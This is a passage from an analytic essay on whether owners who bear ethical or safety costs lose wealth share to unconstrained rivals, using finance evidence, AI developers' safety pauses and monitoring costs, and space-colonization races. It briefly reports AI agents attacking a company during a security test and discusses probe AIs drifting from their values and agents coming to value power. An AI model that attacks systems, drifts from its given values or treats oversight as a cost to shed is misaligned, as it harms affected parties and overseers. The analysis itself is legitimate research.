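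Until then, luck affects the owners' relative wealth more than the gap does. After 139 years, the gap alone would have halved the burdened owner's relative wealth, but if the two started equal, he still has a 38% chance of being the richer one. After 1,600 years, he has a 16% chance.

When the gap in returns is ten times as large, its cumulative effect matches the typical effect of luck a hundred times sooner. A 10% drag reduces a 50% return by five points a year, and a gap of that size matches luck in only 16 years. After 64 years, the burdened owner has about a 2% chance of being ahead. So if AI raised growth that much and the role of luck stayed the same, a drag that no historian could have detected in past economies might be obvious within a generation.

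*Natural Selection in Financial Markets* (Yan, 2008) reached a similar conclusion about investors who are wrong about the economy's growth rate. If all investors have the same preferences, those with wrong beliefs can't survive indefinitely, but when Yan put realistic numbers into the model, selection was "excessively slow". Even slight differences in preferences could let an investor with badly wrong beliefs dominate the market.

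Luck also concentrates wealth, even without a values tax. If two owners start with equal wealth and have the same average growth and the same 20-point spread, there is a one in four chance that after a century one will be more than ten times as rich as the other. After 1,600 years the chance is 77%. They can avoid this by holding the same investments. An owner who excludes some investments for moral reasons gives up part of that protection, even if his remaining investments are just as profitable on average.

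### Volatility

Large swings in returns slow the growth of a fortune even when the average return stays the same. An owner who gains 20% one year and loses 20% the next has 96% of what he started with, although his average return is zero. With swings of 30% he has 91%. For moderate swings, long-run growth is roughly the average return minus half the variance, where variance is the square of the volatility.

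Volatility of 20% lowers an owner's long-run growth rate by 0.2²/2, or 2 percentage points a year, and volatility of 30% lowers it by 4.5 points. If two owners with these volatilities earn the same average return, the more cautious one gains 2.5 points a year on the other, enough to double his relative wealth every 28 years. An owner who loses half a point a year to a drag could more than make up for it by taking less risk than a reckless rival.

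However, investors usually expect a higher return for taking risks. If the volatile portfolio earns 2.5 points more on average, the cautious owner has no advantage, and if it earns still more, he falls behind. Blume and Easley report work by Scott Condie on investors who dislike unknown odds so much that they prepare for the worst case they consider possible. When the whole economy is risky, someone has to bear that risk, and those who do earn a return for it, so the very cautious investors' share of wealth shrinks toward zero.

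### The Kelly rule

John Kelly worked out in 1956 what size of bet makes wealth grow fastest in the long run. His rule is to maximize the expected logarithm of wealth rather than expected wealth. For a bet at even odds with a 60% chance of winning, this means betting 20% of one's wealth each time. The table compares this stake with three others. Its typical results assume that the bettor wins exactly 60% of his bets.

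| Stake | Growth of expected wealth per bet | Typical growth per bet | Typical wealth after 100 bets, starting from 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 2% | 1.5% | 4.5 |
| 20% (Kelly) | 4% | 2.0% | 7.5 |
| 40% | 8% | −0.2% | 0.8 |
| 100% | 20% | ruin | 0 |

A rival who maximizes expected wealth bets everything he has each time. After 20 bets, his expected wealth is 38 times what he started with, but only because he has one chance in 27,000 of being a million times richer, and otherwise he has nothing. If he keeps betting, he is almost certain to be ruined eventually, which would leave the burdened owner wealthier than him.

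This is a danger for anyone who values each extra unit of wealth as much as the last, such as a machine that maximizes paperclips. It doesn't help a burdened owner against a rival who cares about the long run and follows the Kelly rule. A burdened owner may also lose by being too careful. Staking half the Kelly amount reduces typical growth by a quarter, as much as a 25% drag would.

Markets are more complicated than coin tosses because the odds depend on what everyone else buys. The principle still applies, and in Blume and Easley's complete markets an investor follows it by dividing his savings among the possible events according to their true probabilities. He must also save at least as large a fraction as anyone else.

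Prajit Dutta and Roy Radner found in 1999 that firms that maximize the expected discounted value of their dividends are almost certain to fail eventually, while some other rules give a firm a chance of lasting forever. If new firms are varied enough, nearly all the survivors will be firms that did not maximize profits.

### Could gamblers survive as a group?

Bradford De Long and three colleagues argued in 1991 that overconfident investors can thrive as a group. These "noise traders" underestimate the risk of individual assets, so they take more risk and earn higher expected returns. Most of them eventually do badly, but a lucky few might become rich enough to increase the group's share of wealth.

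Blume and Easley object that De Long and his colleagues set prices from outside the model, so the noise traders never have to trade against anyone who could exploit them. They also find a mathematical mistake. A group with infinitely many members always contains someone lucky enough to keep up the group's average, but a real group is finite and eventually runs out of lucky members.

The bettors in the table who stake 40% behave like such a group if each has his own coin. With infinitely many of them, their total wealth would grow by 8% per bet, far faster than a typical Kelly bettor's. But with a thousand of them, there is only about a 6% chance that even one is ahead of a typical Kelly bettor after 5,000 bets. At one bet a year, that is 5,000 years, so gamblers could remain prominent for much of history before disappearing. An owner with many reckless rivals may have to wait far longer for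 them to fail than an owner with only one.

### Force, law and market power

Models of complete markets assume that people keep every promise. An impatient owner can sell his future wages for money to spend now, and he or his heirs must hand over those wages as they are earned. This is why his consumption can fall towards zero, while Becker's impatient families, who can't borrow against their wages, always have them to live on. Which outcome is more realistic depends on whether courts would enforce such debts for centuries. Debtors would have a strong reason to demand that the law change, and they might succeed if they outnumbered the creditors.

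The models also assume that each owner takes prices as given, which becomes less plausible as one owner comes to hold most of the wealth. In Blume and Easley's model, prices reflect that owner's beliefs, but he never uses his position against anyone. A real owner with 99% of the wealth could buy all the land, refuse to sell the burdened owner the machines he needs, or pay for laws that suit his business. He might then increase his share even without faster growth.

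Ramsey thought the most serious thing he had neglected was the possibility that wars and earthquakes would destroy people's savings. He doubted that assuming a very low interest rate could account for them, because they destroy capital as well as the return on it. If a war destroys the same fraction of both fortunes, the ratio between them doesn't change. But an owner who lost half his fortune to his rival's attacks once a century would fall behind by about 0.7 percentage points a year, more than the 0.5 points he would lose to a 10% drag on a return of 5%.

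## How large are the value-driven costs that have been measured?

Most measurements of value-driven costs come from investing, because we can compare an investor's return with what the same money would have earned in the whole market. One of the longest records is that of Norway's sovereign wealth fund, which invests the state's oil revenue and has excluded certain companies for about two decades.

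### The Norwegian fund

Until November 2025, Norway's sovereign wealth fund excluded some companies for their products, such as tobacco or certain weapons, and others for their conduct, such as serious human rights violations or environmental damage. Norges Bank Investment Management's *Responsible investment 2025* compares the fund's benchmark share index with the same index before any exclusions. Since 2006, the exclusions have lowered the index's return by a total of 2.42 percentage points, or 0.03 points a year. Excluding companies for their products cost 3.51 points, mainly because of weapons manufacturers. Excluding companies for their conduct added 1.10 points, the largest part of which came from excluding those that had severely damaged the environment.

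The total of 2.42 points is the difference between two cumulative returns, so it looks larger than the share of wealth lost. An investor who loses 0.03% of wealth every year for 20 years ends up 0.6% poorer. The two figures agree if the index roughly quadrupled, from 100 to about 400, since 2.42 is about 0.6% of 400.

If the cost recurs, it takes 0.03% of the fund each year. Norges Bank, the central bank that manages the fund, has put its real return after costs at 5.39% a year, so the recurring cost is about 0.6% of the return. If the cost has stopped, it was a one-time loss of 0.6%. Either cost is tiny, though the estimate leaves out what Norway spends on deciding which companies to exclude.

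It is hard to tell from the totals whether the cost recurs. Portfolio Adviser reported an overall loss of 1.6 points when the fund was worth about $1 trillion, so the loss seems to have grown by half since then. But losing a fixed fraction of wealth amounts to more percentage points as the index rises. If the index also grew by half between the two estimates, the excluded companies did no better than the rest during that time, and the fund's relative wealth didn't change.

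Excluding weapons manufacturers looks more like a one-time cost. The pensions magazine IPE quotes a Morningstar analyst who put the ten-year return on defence stocks at 320%, against 198% for global shares. Most of the gain came after Russia invaded Ukraine. A dollar in defence stocks therefore grew to 41% more than a dollar in the whole market. If these stocks made up 2% of the market at the start, an investor who left them out would have ended up less than 1% poorer. PFA, a Danish pension fund that dropped its ban on large European arms companies in 2022, earned 371% on its defence investments in the next 34 months. Its director of responsible investment didn't expect such large gains to continue over the next few years.

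Even the sign of the yearly cost is uncertain. Suppose the exclusions make the fund's return differ from the market's by about 0.3 points in a typical year, sometimes up and sometimes down. After 20 years, chance alone could easily produce an average gap of 0.1 points, three times the gap the fund measured. Distinguishing a true cost of 0.03 points from zero with reasonable confidence would take about 400 years of data.

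The fund's other decisions show how much the result depends on the period. The fund also sells shares in companies for purely financial reasons, when it thinks that problems such as corruption or dangerous working conditions will eventually hurt their profits. These sales have added 0.01 points a year since 2012 but cost 0.04 points in 2025. In 2018 the fund sold its shares in a steel producer with a poor safety record. The shares first kept pace with the market and then did slightly better, so the sale looked like a mistake. By 2025 they had fallen so far behind that the sale had earned the fund 115 million kroner.

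### Owners who drop an expensive rule

The Norwegian figure probably understates what ethical rules can cost, because the state suspended them before they became expensive. According to the Dagens PS article *Förslaget*, finance minister Jens Stoltenberg said the government acted so that the fund wouldn't have to sell its shares in Amazon, Microsoft and Alphabet over their work for Israel. The article cites a Norges Bank estimate that excluding those three companies and Meta would have cost the fund 533 billion kroner between 2012 and 2025. That is roughly 2% of the fund's current value and several times the measured cost of all its ethical exclusions.

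While the rules remain suspended, Norges Bank can reverse existing exclusions but cannot add new ones. An expert group has recommended letting the fund invest in companies that make nuclear weapons. IPE expects a final decision next year.

Other investors have changed their rules as defence stocks rose. KPA Pension in Sweden dropped a ban on defence companies that dated from the 1990s, partly for higher returns and partly because many of its customers had come to see weapons as necessary for Europe's security. The Church of England's pension fund tightened its rule and now excludes companies that earn more than 5% of their revenue from defence, down from 10%. In London, advisers to the Waltham Forest Pension Fund found that divesting from defence entirely would do the fund no significant financial harm.

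A record of what owners paid leaves out the costs they avoided by giving up a value. A burdened owner who would never give up his value should therefore expect to pay more than the average ethical investor has paid so far, especially if the companies he objects to become a large part of the market.

### Shunned stocks

*The price of sin* (Hong and Kacperczyk, 2009) covers a longer record, that of American companies selling alcohol, tobacco and gambling, which many investors have avoided for generations. According to Financial Advisor's *Sin Stocks Outperform, Study Says*, their shares returned 2.5% a year more between 1926 and 2006, after adjusting for risk, than shares in similar businesses that fewer people object to, such as makers of food and soft drinks.

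The usual explanation for the higher returns on shunned stocks is that when many investors refuse to buy a share, its price falls, and whoever does buy it gets the same profits for less money. Tobacco companies also risk enormous lawsuits, so part of the extra return may be compensation for that risk. A later replication found that the shunned stocks kept outperforming from 2009 to 2018. David Blitz and Frank Fabozzi argued in 2017 that investors get no separate reward for holding these stocks, because other highly profitable companies that expand cautiously have done equally well. If they are right, an investor could avoid tobacco and still earn the higher return by buying those companies instead.

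Avoiding these stocks costs an owner much less than 2.5% of their wealth a year, because the stocks are a small part of the market. If they make up 2% of it, an owner who holds everything else loses 0.05% a year compared with a rival who holds the whole market. This is close to the 0.04 percentage points a year that the Norwegian fund lost by excluding companies because of their products, although the two estimates cover different companies and periods.

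A rival could try to gain more by holding only shunned stocks. With a 2.5% advantage a year, he would halve the burdened owner's odds every 28 years. But he would have to accept the risk of owning only a few kinds of business, and he couldn't continue once he owned more than 2% of all shares, because there wouldn't be enough tobacco companies and casinos left to buy.

If shunned stocks are cheap only because some investors refuse to buy them, the advantage of owning them shrinks as those investors' share of wealth falls. Suppose the burdened owner falls behind by 0.05% a year when he has half of all wealth, and by proportionally less as his share shrinks. His share then takes about 3,100 years to fall from a half to a quarter and another 4,800 to fall to an eighth, compared with 2,200 and 1,700 years at a constant 0.05%. His share still tends to zero, but each halving takes longer than the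 one before.

Eight decades of higher returns would be hard to explain by a single rise in price, so this is better evidence for a recurring cost than anything in the Norwegian record. However, it covers only a few industries and only investors who refuse to buy shares. Someone who refuses to use a profitable method in his own business doesn't make that method cheaper for others in the same way, so his cost might not shrink as his share of wealth falls.

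### When favoured assets rise in price

Some ethical investors appear to have made money from their values, but asset-pricing theory explains why past returns can be a misleading guide to expected ones. *Sustainable Investing in Equilibrium* (Pástor, Stambaugh and Taylor, 2020) models a market in which some investors enjoy owning green companies. They are willing to pay more for these shares, which lowers the return they can expect. Green shares also tend to hold their value when climate news is bad, and investors accept a lower return for that protection. Green shares can still outperform for a while if investors come to like them more or if customers buy more green products.

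A simple example shows the two effects separately. Two companies, one of them green, each pay out $5 per share every year forever, and at first each share costs $100, a return of 5%. Investors then come to prefer the green company and accept 4.5% from it, so its share price rises to $111. An owner who already held green shares gains 11% at once, but from then on earns half a percentage point a year less than a rival who holds the other company, a return 10% lower.

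After ten years the green owner is still about 6% ahead, even though his values have cost him half a point a year since the first day. Someone who looked only at those ten years would conclude that his values earn him half a point a year. The rival takes about 21 years to draw level, and then pulls ahead for good. To distinguish a gain of this kind from a lasting advantage, a study has to cover several decades or separate changes in price from changes in earnings.

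The same reasoning applies in reverse to weapons manufacturers. If investors who used to avoid their shares have become willing to buy them, share prices have risen once, and people who buy at the new prices should expect lower returns than before. The Norwegian fund's recent loss would then overstate the future cost of excluding these companies. But governments have also ordered more weapons, and if orders keep growing faster than investors expect, the shares could keep outperforming.

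### Giving money away

Spending on good causes costs far more than ethical investment does. A private foundation in the United States must generally distribute about 5% of its investment assets each year, mostly as grants. Because the law sets this cost as a yearly fraction of wealth, we know it recurs without needing decades of data on returns.

If the foundation earned the Norwegian fund's 5.39% after inflation and paid out 5%, its real wealth would grow by about 0.4% a year. After 50 years it would be 22% richer, while a rival who earned the same return and reinvested everything would be almost 15 times as rich as at the start. If the two had started with equal wealth, the foundation would then have less than 8% of their combined wealth. At a real return of 3%, the foundation would shrink by 2% a year. Foundations pay much less tax on their income than most private investors, which offsets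 part of the payout when the rival is one of those investors.

Norway's government similarly limits withdrawals from its own fund by tying them over time to the fund's expected real return, which it estimates at 3%. It says withdrawals in a normal year should be well below that level. Withdrawals will pay for about 27% of the central government's budget in 2026.

If Norway spent the full 3% of its fund on public services each year, it would spend a hundred times as much as it has lost in an average year by excluding companies. For an owner who wants to keep his share of wealth, how much he gives away therefore matters much more than which companies he refuses to invest in. This comparison understates the cost of acting on values for an owner who runs his own businesses, because he may have to reject methods that would raise all of his returns.

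A foundation that follows the 5% rule loses half of its relative wealth every 14 years, while a donor who gave away half his fortune in one year would take that loss only once.

### Lasting differences between households

Returns also differ widely among investors with no particular scruples. *Heterogeneity and Persistence in Returns to Wealth* (Fagereng, Guiso and colleagues, 2020) used 12 years of tax records covering Norway's whole population. The standard deviation of individuals' average returns on net worth was 22.1%, more than 700 times the yearly cost of the Norwegian fund's exclusions. Returns differed even between people who held the same narrow class of asset, and richer people tended to earn more.

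Fagereng and colleagues found that the same people tend to keep earning high or low returns, which suggests that this variation is not just luck that would even out over time. They attribute this persistence partly to lasting differences in how much risk people take and how much they have to invest, and partly to financial knowledge and a talent for business. Parents with high returns also tend to have children with high returns. In a 2016 version of the paper, permanent differences between individuals accounted for 60% of the variation that their statistical model explained, which is less than 60% of all variation.

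Lasting differences of this kind work like a drag or a levy. Twelve years of records can show that a difference lasts that long, but not that it lasts for centuries. In the 2016 version, the link between parents and children is only "(mildly)" present.

None of the causes that Fagereng and colleagues identify is a moral scruple, so their results don't measure a values tax. Individual returns vary so much in their results that a researcher would need about 16,000 scrupulous households and 16,000 unscrupulous ones to detect a gap of half a point between the groups. Norway has enough people, but its tax records don't show who has scruples. Even if they did, scrupulous people might also differ in wealth, education or willingness to take risks, any of which could produce the same gap.

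### Why large fortunes dissolve

Many large fortunes have shrunk relative to the economy, for reasons that mostly have little to do with scruples. We might have expected lasting differences in returns to leave the richest families of the past owning nearly everything by now.

In a worked example of how several ordinary causes add up, a family's fortune earns 5% a year after inflation. The family spends 2% of it each year, pays a 40% inheritance tax every 30 years and divides what remains between two children in each generation.

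| Cause | Effect on each heir's wealth per year |
|---|---|
| Investment returns | +5.0% |
| Spending | −2.0% |
| Inheritance tax | −1.7% |
| Division between two heirs | −2.3% |
| All causes together | −1.0% |

After 90 years, each of the eight great-grandchildren has 40% of what the founder had. The family as a whole is 3.2 times as rich as he was, but a rival who reinvested everything, paid no tax and had no heirs would be 90 times as rich. Dividing the fortune among heirs accounts for the largest part of the decline in each heir's fortune but doesn't reduce the family's total.

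Only some of this is a values tax. Spending is one if the rival doesn't spend, and so is leaving the money to children who may not reinvest it. Inheritance tax puts the family at a disadvantage only if the rival can avoid it. Companies and states have no heirs and never pay it, and the same could be true of a fund that an AI manages forever. So the habits that broke up human fortunes might not restrain such an owner.

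Luck also affects who stays among the richest. People usually become extremely rich by earning much higher returns than everyone else for a time, often from a single company. If their later returns are merely average, they drop down the rankings even if they spend nothing. Lists of the richest people only estimate each person's wealth. They don't show whether someone dropped off because of average returns, a bad investment, spending, taxes, gifts to charity or division among relatives, so the speed at which names disappear is weak evidence of the size of any values tax.

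### AI developers

The costs that matter most for a future with advanced AI are harder to express as a fraction of wealth. Safety training can lower an AI system's scores on ability tests, but a lower score doesn't translate directly into lower income. We can convert the drop in score into a delay if we know how fast scores are rising. For example, if safety training lowers a system's score by 2 points and new systems gain 20 points every six months, the developer is about 18 days behind a rival who skipped the training.

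The developer may stay 18 days behind, or it may fall further behind with each generation if safer systems are worse at helping to design their successors. Researchers can't tell which is happening from a single comparison of test scores before and after training. They would have to follow several generations of systems.

Much of this training, like the work on InstructGPT, also makes a system easier to sell, so a developer with no scruples would pay for it too.

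Pauses in training are easier to measure, at least in days. OpenAI announced in August 2026 that it had paused some training of its latest models for two weeks after its agents attacked the AI company Hugging Face during a security test. Anthropic reported the same month that it had suspended some of its riskier training for several weeks. Anthropic estimated in *When AI builds itself* (2026) that the length of the tasks AI systems can complete doubles about every four months. A developer that made no progress at all for two weeks while a rival kept up that pace would fall about 8% behind.

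The 8% is an upper bound for a two-week pause, because the pauses covered only part of each company's training and researchers could work on other things in the meantime. It is also a gap in ability rather than wealth, and a system that can handle tasks 8% shorter doesn't necessarily earn 8% less. Two companies that pause for the same length of time don't fall behind each other, though both may fall behind a third. A pause may also recover some of its cost by helping a developer avoid the lawsuits and lost customers it can expect if its systems attack other companies.

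A single pause has a level effect, but pauses may recur. In September 2026, OpenAI stopped a wider range of work on its most capable models and said it would resume training only once it was confident in additional safeguards. A developer that had to stop completely for two weeks every year would lose about 4% of its working time, a drag of 4%.

Monitoring can eventually set a developer back more than a pause would, while attracting much less attention. Suppose a developer uses 2% of its computing power to check what its systems are doing, and its growth depends on the other 98%. The loss recurs with all the computing it does, so it is a drag of 2%. At one doubling every four months, it takes a little less than two years for this drag to set the developer back more than a complete two-week pause would.

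### Which costs can we project?

The next table compares investors' recurring costs, assuming that each cost stays the same fraction of wealth. The figure for shunned stocks again assumes that they make up 2% of the market, and the drags assume a return of 5.39%.

| Cost | Yearly levy | Equivalent drag | Time for the odds to halve |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% foundation payout | 5% | 93% | 14 years |
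| Norwegian withdrawals at the full 3% | 3% | 56% | 23 years |
| Avoiding shunned stocks | 0.05% | 0.9% | 1,400 years |
| Norwegian exclusions | 0.03% | 0.6% | 2,300 years |

We can project the two payouts with some confidence, at least while the rules stay the same. If AI raised returns to 50%, a 5% payout would equal a drag of only 10%, but the foundation's odds would still halve every 14 years.

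We don't know whether the cost of ethical investment stays fixed or rises with returns. If the Norwegian fund's cost stays at 0.03 percentage points a year when returns rise to 50%, the odds still halve every 2,300 years, but if it rises in proportion to returns, they halve every 250 years. We can't tell which is right from two decades of ordinary growth, because average returns never changed enough to show whether the cost changed with them. The estimate for shunned stocks has the same weakness, although its longer record gives more reason to think that some cost recurs.

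The costs to AI developers are the hardest to project. The 2026 pauses put a rough limit on the cost of a single short delay, but there have been too few of them to estimate how often they will recur. To project the cost of safety training and monitoring, we would need to know by what fraction they reduce each developer's growth over several generations of systems, and whether that fraction is falling.

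## Will growth last long enough for a small drag to matter?

A constant drag reduces an owner's share of wealth to zero only if growth never ends. If growth ends after a rival's wealth has doubled N times, a drag of τ will have multiplied the ratio of the owner's wealth to the rival's by 2^(−τN), and the owner's share will stop falling. A 1% drag takes a hundred doublings to halve that ratio, so the harm it does depends on how many doublings are left.

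### Counting the remaining doublings

Energy gives a rough count, because almost everything people make or do uses some of it and physics limits the supply. Gray (2021), in *How Far Can Civilization Go?*, discusses the Kardashev scale, the classic ranking of civilizations by energy use. In Carl Sagan's version, a civilization that uses P watts is rated (log₁₀ P − 6)/10. *The Physics of Intergalactic Force Projection* (2026), from a blog series on competition between galaxies, puts humanity at about 0.73, or 2×10^13 watts.

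At the Earth's distance from the Sun, each square metre facing the Sun receives about 1,361 watts. A sphere with that distance as its radius has an area of 2.8×10^23 square metres, so the Sun gives off 3.8×10^26 watts. That is 19 trillion times the power people use now, or about 44 doublings. Energy use would take about 1,500 years to grow that much at 2% a year, or 44 years if it doubled every year.

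The table shows the burdened owner's odds if he and his rival start equal and growth stops at one of three points. The last row is for a case in which people can reach a billion galaxies, each with a hundred billion stars like the Sun.

| Growth stops when people use | Doublings left | Odds with a 10% drag | Odds with a 1% drag | Odds with a 0.1% drag |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| all the sunlight that reaches the Earth | 13 | 0.40 | 0.91 | 0.99 |
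| the Sun's whole output | 44 | 0.05 | 0.74 | 0.97 |
| the output of 10^20 stars | 111 | 0.0005 | 0.46 | 0.93 |

By the time people use the Sun's whole output, a 10% drag leaves the burdened owner with less than 5% of the total, a 1% drag with 42% and a 0.1% drag with 49%. The rival's wealth doubles slightly more often than the total because he ends up with more than half of it, but this adds at most one doubling. A 2.3% drag would halve the owner's odds over this period. If the Norwegian fund's exclusions really are a 0.6% drag, they would reduce its odds by only 17% over the same period.

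The effect of a yearly levy depends on the number of years instead. If the 44 doublings took 1,500 years, a 1% levy would reduce the odds to less than one in a million. If they took 44 years, it would reduce them only to 0.64.

### Can wealth grow without more energy?

One objection is that wealth could keep doubling after energy use stops growing, because a better medicine or a better film can be worth more without using more energy. In many rich countries, output has kept rising while energy use has hardly changed.

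If people eventually get a million times as much value from each joule as they do now, that adds 20 doublings to the 44 from energy, for a total of 64. A 10% drag then reduces the odds to 0.01, a 1% drag to 0.64 and a 0.1% drag to 0.96. So even a very large improvement in efficiency changes the result for small drags only a little.

If efficiency improved without limit, growth would never end, and any constant drag would shrink the share toward zero. Physics limits some kinds of efficiency. For example, a computer at room temperature needs at least 3×10^−21 joules to erase one bit of information. But nobody has shown a limit to how much people could value what they make with a given amount of energy.

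In that case, the burdened owner's loss depends on how he holds his energy. If he buys it at auction every year, a richer rival will outbid him for more and more of it. If he owns a fixed part of the Sun's output and never sells it, he can keep feeding the same number of people or running the same number of machines, even as his share of wealth at market prices falls towards zero. For an owner who mainly wants physical resources and has secure title to them, the relevant doublings are therefore those of energy.

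### Who gets the Sun?

The calculation also assumes that both owners can keep buying energy in proportion to their wealth. *3 stages of competition for the long term future* gives a reason to doubt this. It treats economic strength on Earth as a means of winning a later contest for the solar system, where the Sun has 99.8% of the mass and practically all the energy. A country could win by investing so much in space manufacturing that other countries would refuse to match it, because doing so would weaken their economies and their security on Earth.

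A growth maximizer would find such an investment easier than an owner who has people to support. The timing of the move into space also makes small drags more dangerous. The sunlight that reaches the Earth can support only 13 of the 44 doublings, and the other 31 require collectors in space. After 13 doublings, a 1% drag lowers the burdened owner's odds only to 0.91. But if the richer owner can then seize the rest of the Sun's output, odds of 0.91 are as bad as odds of 0.4. A limit on the number of doublings therefore protects the burdened owner only if the poorer owner still gets a share in proportion to his wealth.

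### Expansion at a limited speed

Once people use all the Sun's energy, they can get more only by reaching other stars, and nothing travels faster than light. If a civilization spreads in all directions at a constant speed, the volume it occupies grows with the cube of time. After a million years of expansion, doubling that volume takes another 260,000 years. After a billion years, it takes another 260 million.

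Saving a larger fraction of the resources already claimed doesn't speed up expansion unless it makes the outermost probes travel faster. A civilization can therefore spend freely at home without falling behind, as long as its frontier keeps moving.

In 2012, Carl Shulman, a researcher who studies the long-run future, imagined two civilizations that start to colonize an otherwise empty universe at about the same time. The Eudaimonians want to fill it with people who lead rich, happy lives, and the Locusts want only to expand as fast as possible. Shulman argued that the Eudaimonians would be almost exactly as competitive as the Locusts, because they could expand at nearly full speed until they reached the most distant accessible galaxies and produce welfare afterwards.

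Both civilizations would send probes that build copies of themselves at each stop. Each probe would need engines, fuel, factories, protection against impacts, and a capable AI with an enormous store of astronomical and technical data. The Eudaimonians would only have to add an instruction to produce welfare later, or to obey further orders that travel behind the frontier. Shulman guessed that this might increase the data by one part in a billion. Since data would make up a tiny part of the probe's mass, the instruction might slow the probe by only one part in a trillion. Over 10 billion light-years, the Eudaimonians would then fall a hundredth of a light-year behind the Locusts.

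To work out how large a speed penalty would matter, suppose the civilizations start 10 light-years apart, each keeps the stars it reaches first, and either can fly past the other's territory. The slower one reaches all the stars near it first, but the faster one eventually overtakes it in every direction. With a penalty of ε, the region the slower one reaches first is about 10/ε light-years wide. The next table assumes that both can travel up to 10 billion light-years from home, and otherwise ignores the expansion of space.

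| Speed penalty | Width of the region the slower civilization reaches first | Its share of reachable space |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1,000 light-years | about 10^−22 |
| one in a million | 10 million light-years | about 10^−10 |
| one in a billion | 10 billion light-years | 12.5% |
| one in 10 billion | wider than reachable space | 46% |
| one in a trillion | wider than reachable space | 49.96% |

The outcome changes abruptly when the penalty is around one part in a billion. Shulman's guess is a thousand times smaller, which leaves plenty of room for error, but a penalty of even one part in a million would reduce the slower civilization's share of wealth to almost nothing.

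Shulman pointed out that in an unlimited universe any penalty would be decisive, because the faster probes would eventually surround the slower ones and take nearly everything beyond them. But space is expanding, and distant galaxies recede faster than near ones, so probes can reach only those within a few billion light-years. They run out of reachable galaxies before a tiny difference in speed has had time to matter.

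His conclusion therefore depends on the reachable region being finite. It also depends on whether copies of the probes keep their original values and whether a civilization can defend the stars it has claimed.

### Spending later

The case for putting off spending also applies before anyone leaves the solar system. An owner who bears a 10% drag for ten doublings halves his odds, whether they are the first or last ten of the 44. But he has about 17 billion times as much to spend during the last ten. If he wants to do as much good as possible for a given loss of share, he should wait. If he can wait until growth has stopped, he can spend his whole income each year without losing any more of his share.

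An owner can't postpone feeding people who are alive now. He also can't postpone a refusal to use cruel methods, since he would have to use them in the meantime. A reader raised this second problem with Shulman, asking whether the probes themselves might suffer. Shulman replied that a probe would be mostly engines, fuel and shielding, with little room for computation. Even if its control programs suffered as badly as possible, he thought the later welfare would outweigh their suffering because it would involve far more resources. That answer works for an owner who weighs good experiences against bad ones. An owner with a strict rule against causing suffering would still have to build a different probe, and he could lose almost everything if it were even slightly slower.

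### Burning the commons

The economist Robin Hanson describes a much bleaker form of colonization, which he calls burning the cosmic commons. Colonists who use up resources to travel faster arrive before those who conserve them, so competition favours using up more and more. Carlsmith gives this as a standard example of a race that leaves every participant worse off. They would all prefer a slower race, but anyone who slowed down alone would lose out to the others.

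Near the speed of light, small gains in speed take a lot of energy. A probe needs three and a half times as much energy to reach 99.9% of the speed of light as to reach 99%, and it travels only 0.9% faster. To come within one part in a billion of the speed of light, each kilogram needs as much energy as 22,000 kilograms of matter would release if converted entirely into energy. A colonist willing to use enough energy can always go slightly faster, and the table shows that a slight advantage in speed is enough to win the race.

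Shulman accepted that burning resources might help and argued that the Eudaimonians should do it too, at first. If burning one star system lets them claim many others, more resources end up supporting happy lives. The benefit shrinks as the universe fills up, because extra speed gains fewer new stars. The Eudaimonians could therefore cut back well before the end, and would have no reason to burn the last systems they reach.

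This strategy protects their share, but it may use up most of the resources they wanted. If both civilizations had to burn nine tenths of everything they reached, the Eudaimonians would still claim half of the universe, but only 5% of its original resources would be left for happy lives. Shulman's one part in a trillion covers only the resources needed to carry the instruction, not those burned to keep up with a rival who burns everything.

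Hanson replied to Shulman that the strategy could work for a civilization that controls a large part of the frontier at the start. That civilization would have to compete as aggressively as everyone else and use a star system for its own purposes only once the system had fallen too far behind the frontier to affect it. He thought this would take a lot of foresight and self-control. Shulman answered that programming self-control into a probe is a different problem from finding a human with that much patience.

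Two civilizations that both want to use the resources could agree to burn less. Carlsmith's "locusts", like Shulman's, have no motive to agree, because they value growth and consumption for their own sake. In Carlsmith's example, a paperclip maximizer would think it crazy to burn a galaxy for a 1% gain in speed, but a locust would be glad to do it. A civilization already moving at 99% of the speed of light could gain at most about 1% more speed. That gain is still ten million times larger than the penalty at which the slower civilization's share collapses.

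Carlsmith admits choosing locusts as the rival is "a little cheat-sy", because he picked the one value system that wants exactly what others would agree to avoid. Real competitors may never include anything like it. But he thinks competition pushes agents toward such values. An agent that begins to value power or growth for its own sake may gain an advantage over one that values them only as a means, so even an agent that is only partly like a locust could be a problem. He also says the severity of the danger depends on the physics of space colonization, in which he isn't an expert.

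### Do copies keep their values?

Shulman relied on error correction to keep the probes' instructions intact. A line of probes that travels 10 billion light-years and copies itself every million would pass through 10,000 generations. If each copy had a one in a million chance of losing its purpose, 99% of such lines would arrive with their purpose intact.

The remaining 1% could still matter a lot. If one of the altered lines travelled faster than the rest, it would reach unclaimed stars first, and its descendants could dominate the frontier. This depends on how much faster a line could travel than the original probes. If they already travel as fast as physics allows, an altered line gains no advantage at the frontier and takes only the stars it happens to settle. So the more the Eudaimonians are willing to burn for speed, the smaller the risk from copies that lose their values. The probes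 also have to switch from expansion to welfare at the right time. Competition wouldn't remove an error in that part of the program, because the error wouldn't affect their speed.

### Can the first to arrive defend what they claim?

A commenter on Carlsmith's talk saw perhaps an 80% chance that war in space would favour the defender, and concluded that leaving locusts entirely unrestrained might lose about 20% of the future's value in expectation. This calculation assumes that all value is lost in the other 20% of cases and none in the 80%.

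The commenter's reason, given in the discussion of Carlsmith's talk, is that things in space are far apart and reaching them quickly takes a lot of resources. Whoever gets to a resource first can defend it using a small fraction of it, while an attacker would have to use far more. However, this protects only what has already been claimed. If locusts travel even one part in a million faster, they reach nearly everything first, and strong defences then protect their claims too. The estimate of 20% therefore also depends on the others matching the locusts' speed without using up much of what they want to keep.

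80,000 Hours' *war in space* presents AI researcher Beren Millidge's analysis of a war between galaxies. He also concludes that the defender has a strong advantage if both sides are equally capable and well prepared, though he isn't a physicist and says he could easily be wrong. He considers three kinds of weapon.

- Lasers could destroy almost anything they hit, and the target would have no warning. But an attacker d light-years away sees the target as it was d years ago, and the beam takes another d years to arrive. *The Physics of Intergalactic Force Projection* calls this a gap of 2d years. For Andromeda, about 2.5 million light-years away, it is 5 million years. Stars move predictably over that time, but small habitats on irregular paths don't.

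- Projectiles travelling at nearly the speed of light can correct their aim as they approach. At 90% of the speed of light, however, one launched from Andromeda would arrive about 280,000 years after the light from its launch. The defender would only have to damage its sensors and push it slightly off course.

- Invasion ships have to slow down at the end of the journey. They must carry fuel for this, and braking makes them highly visible to a defender who has all of its industry nearby.

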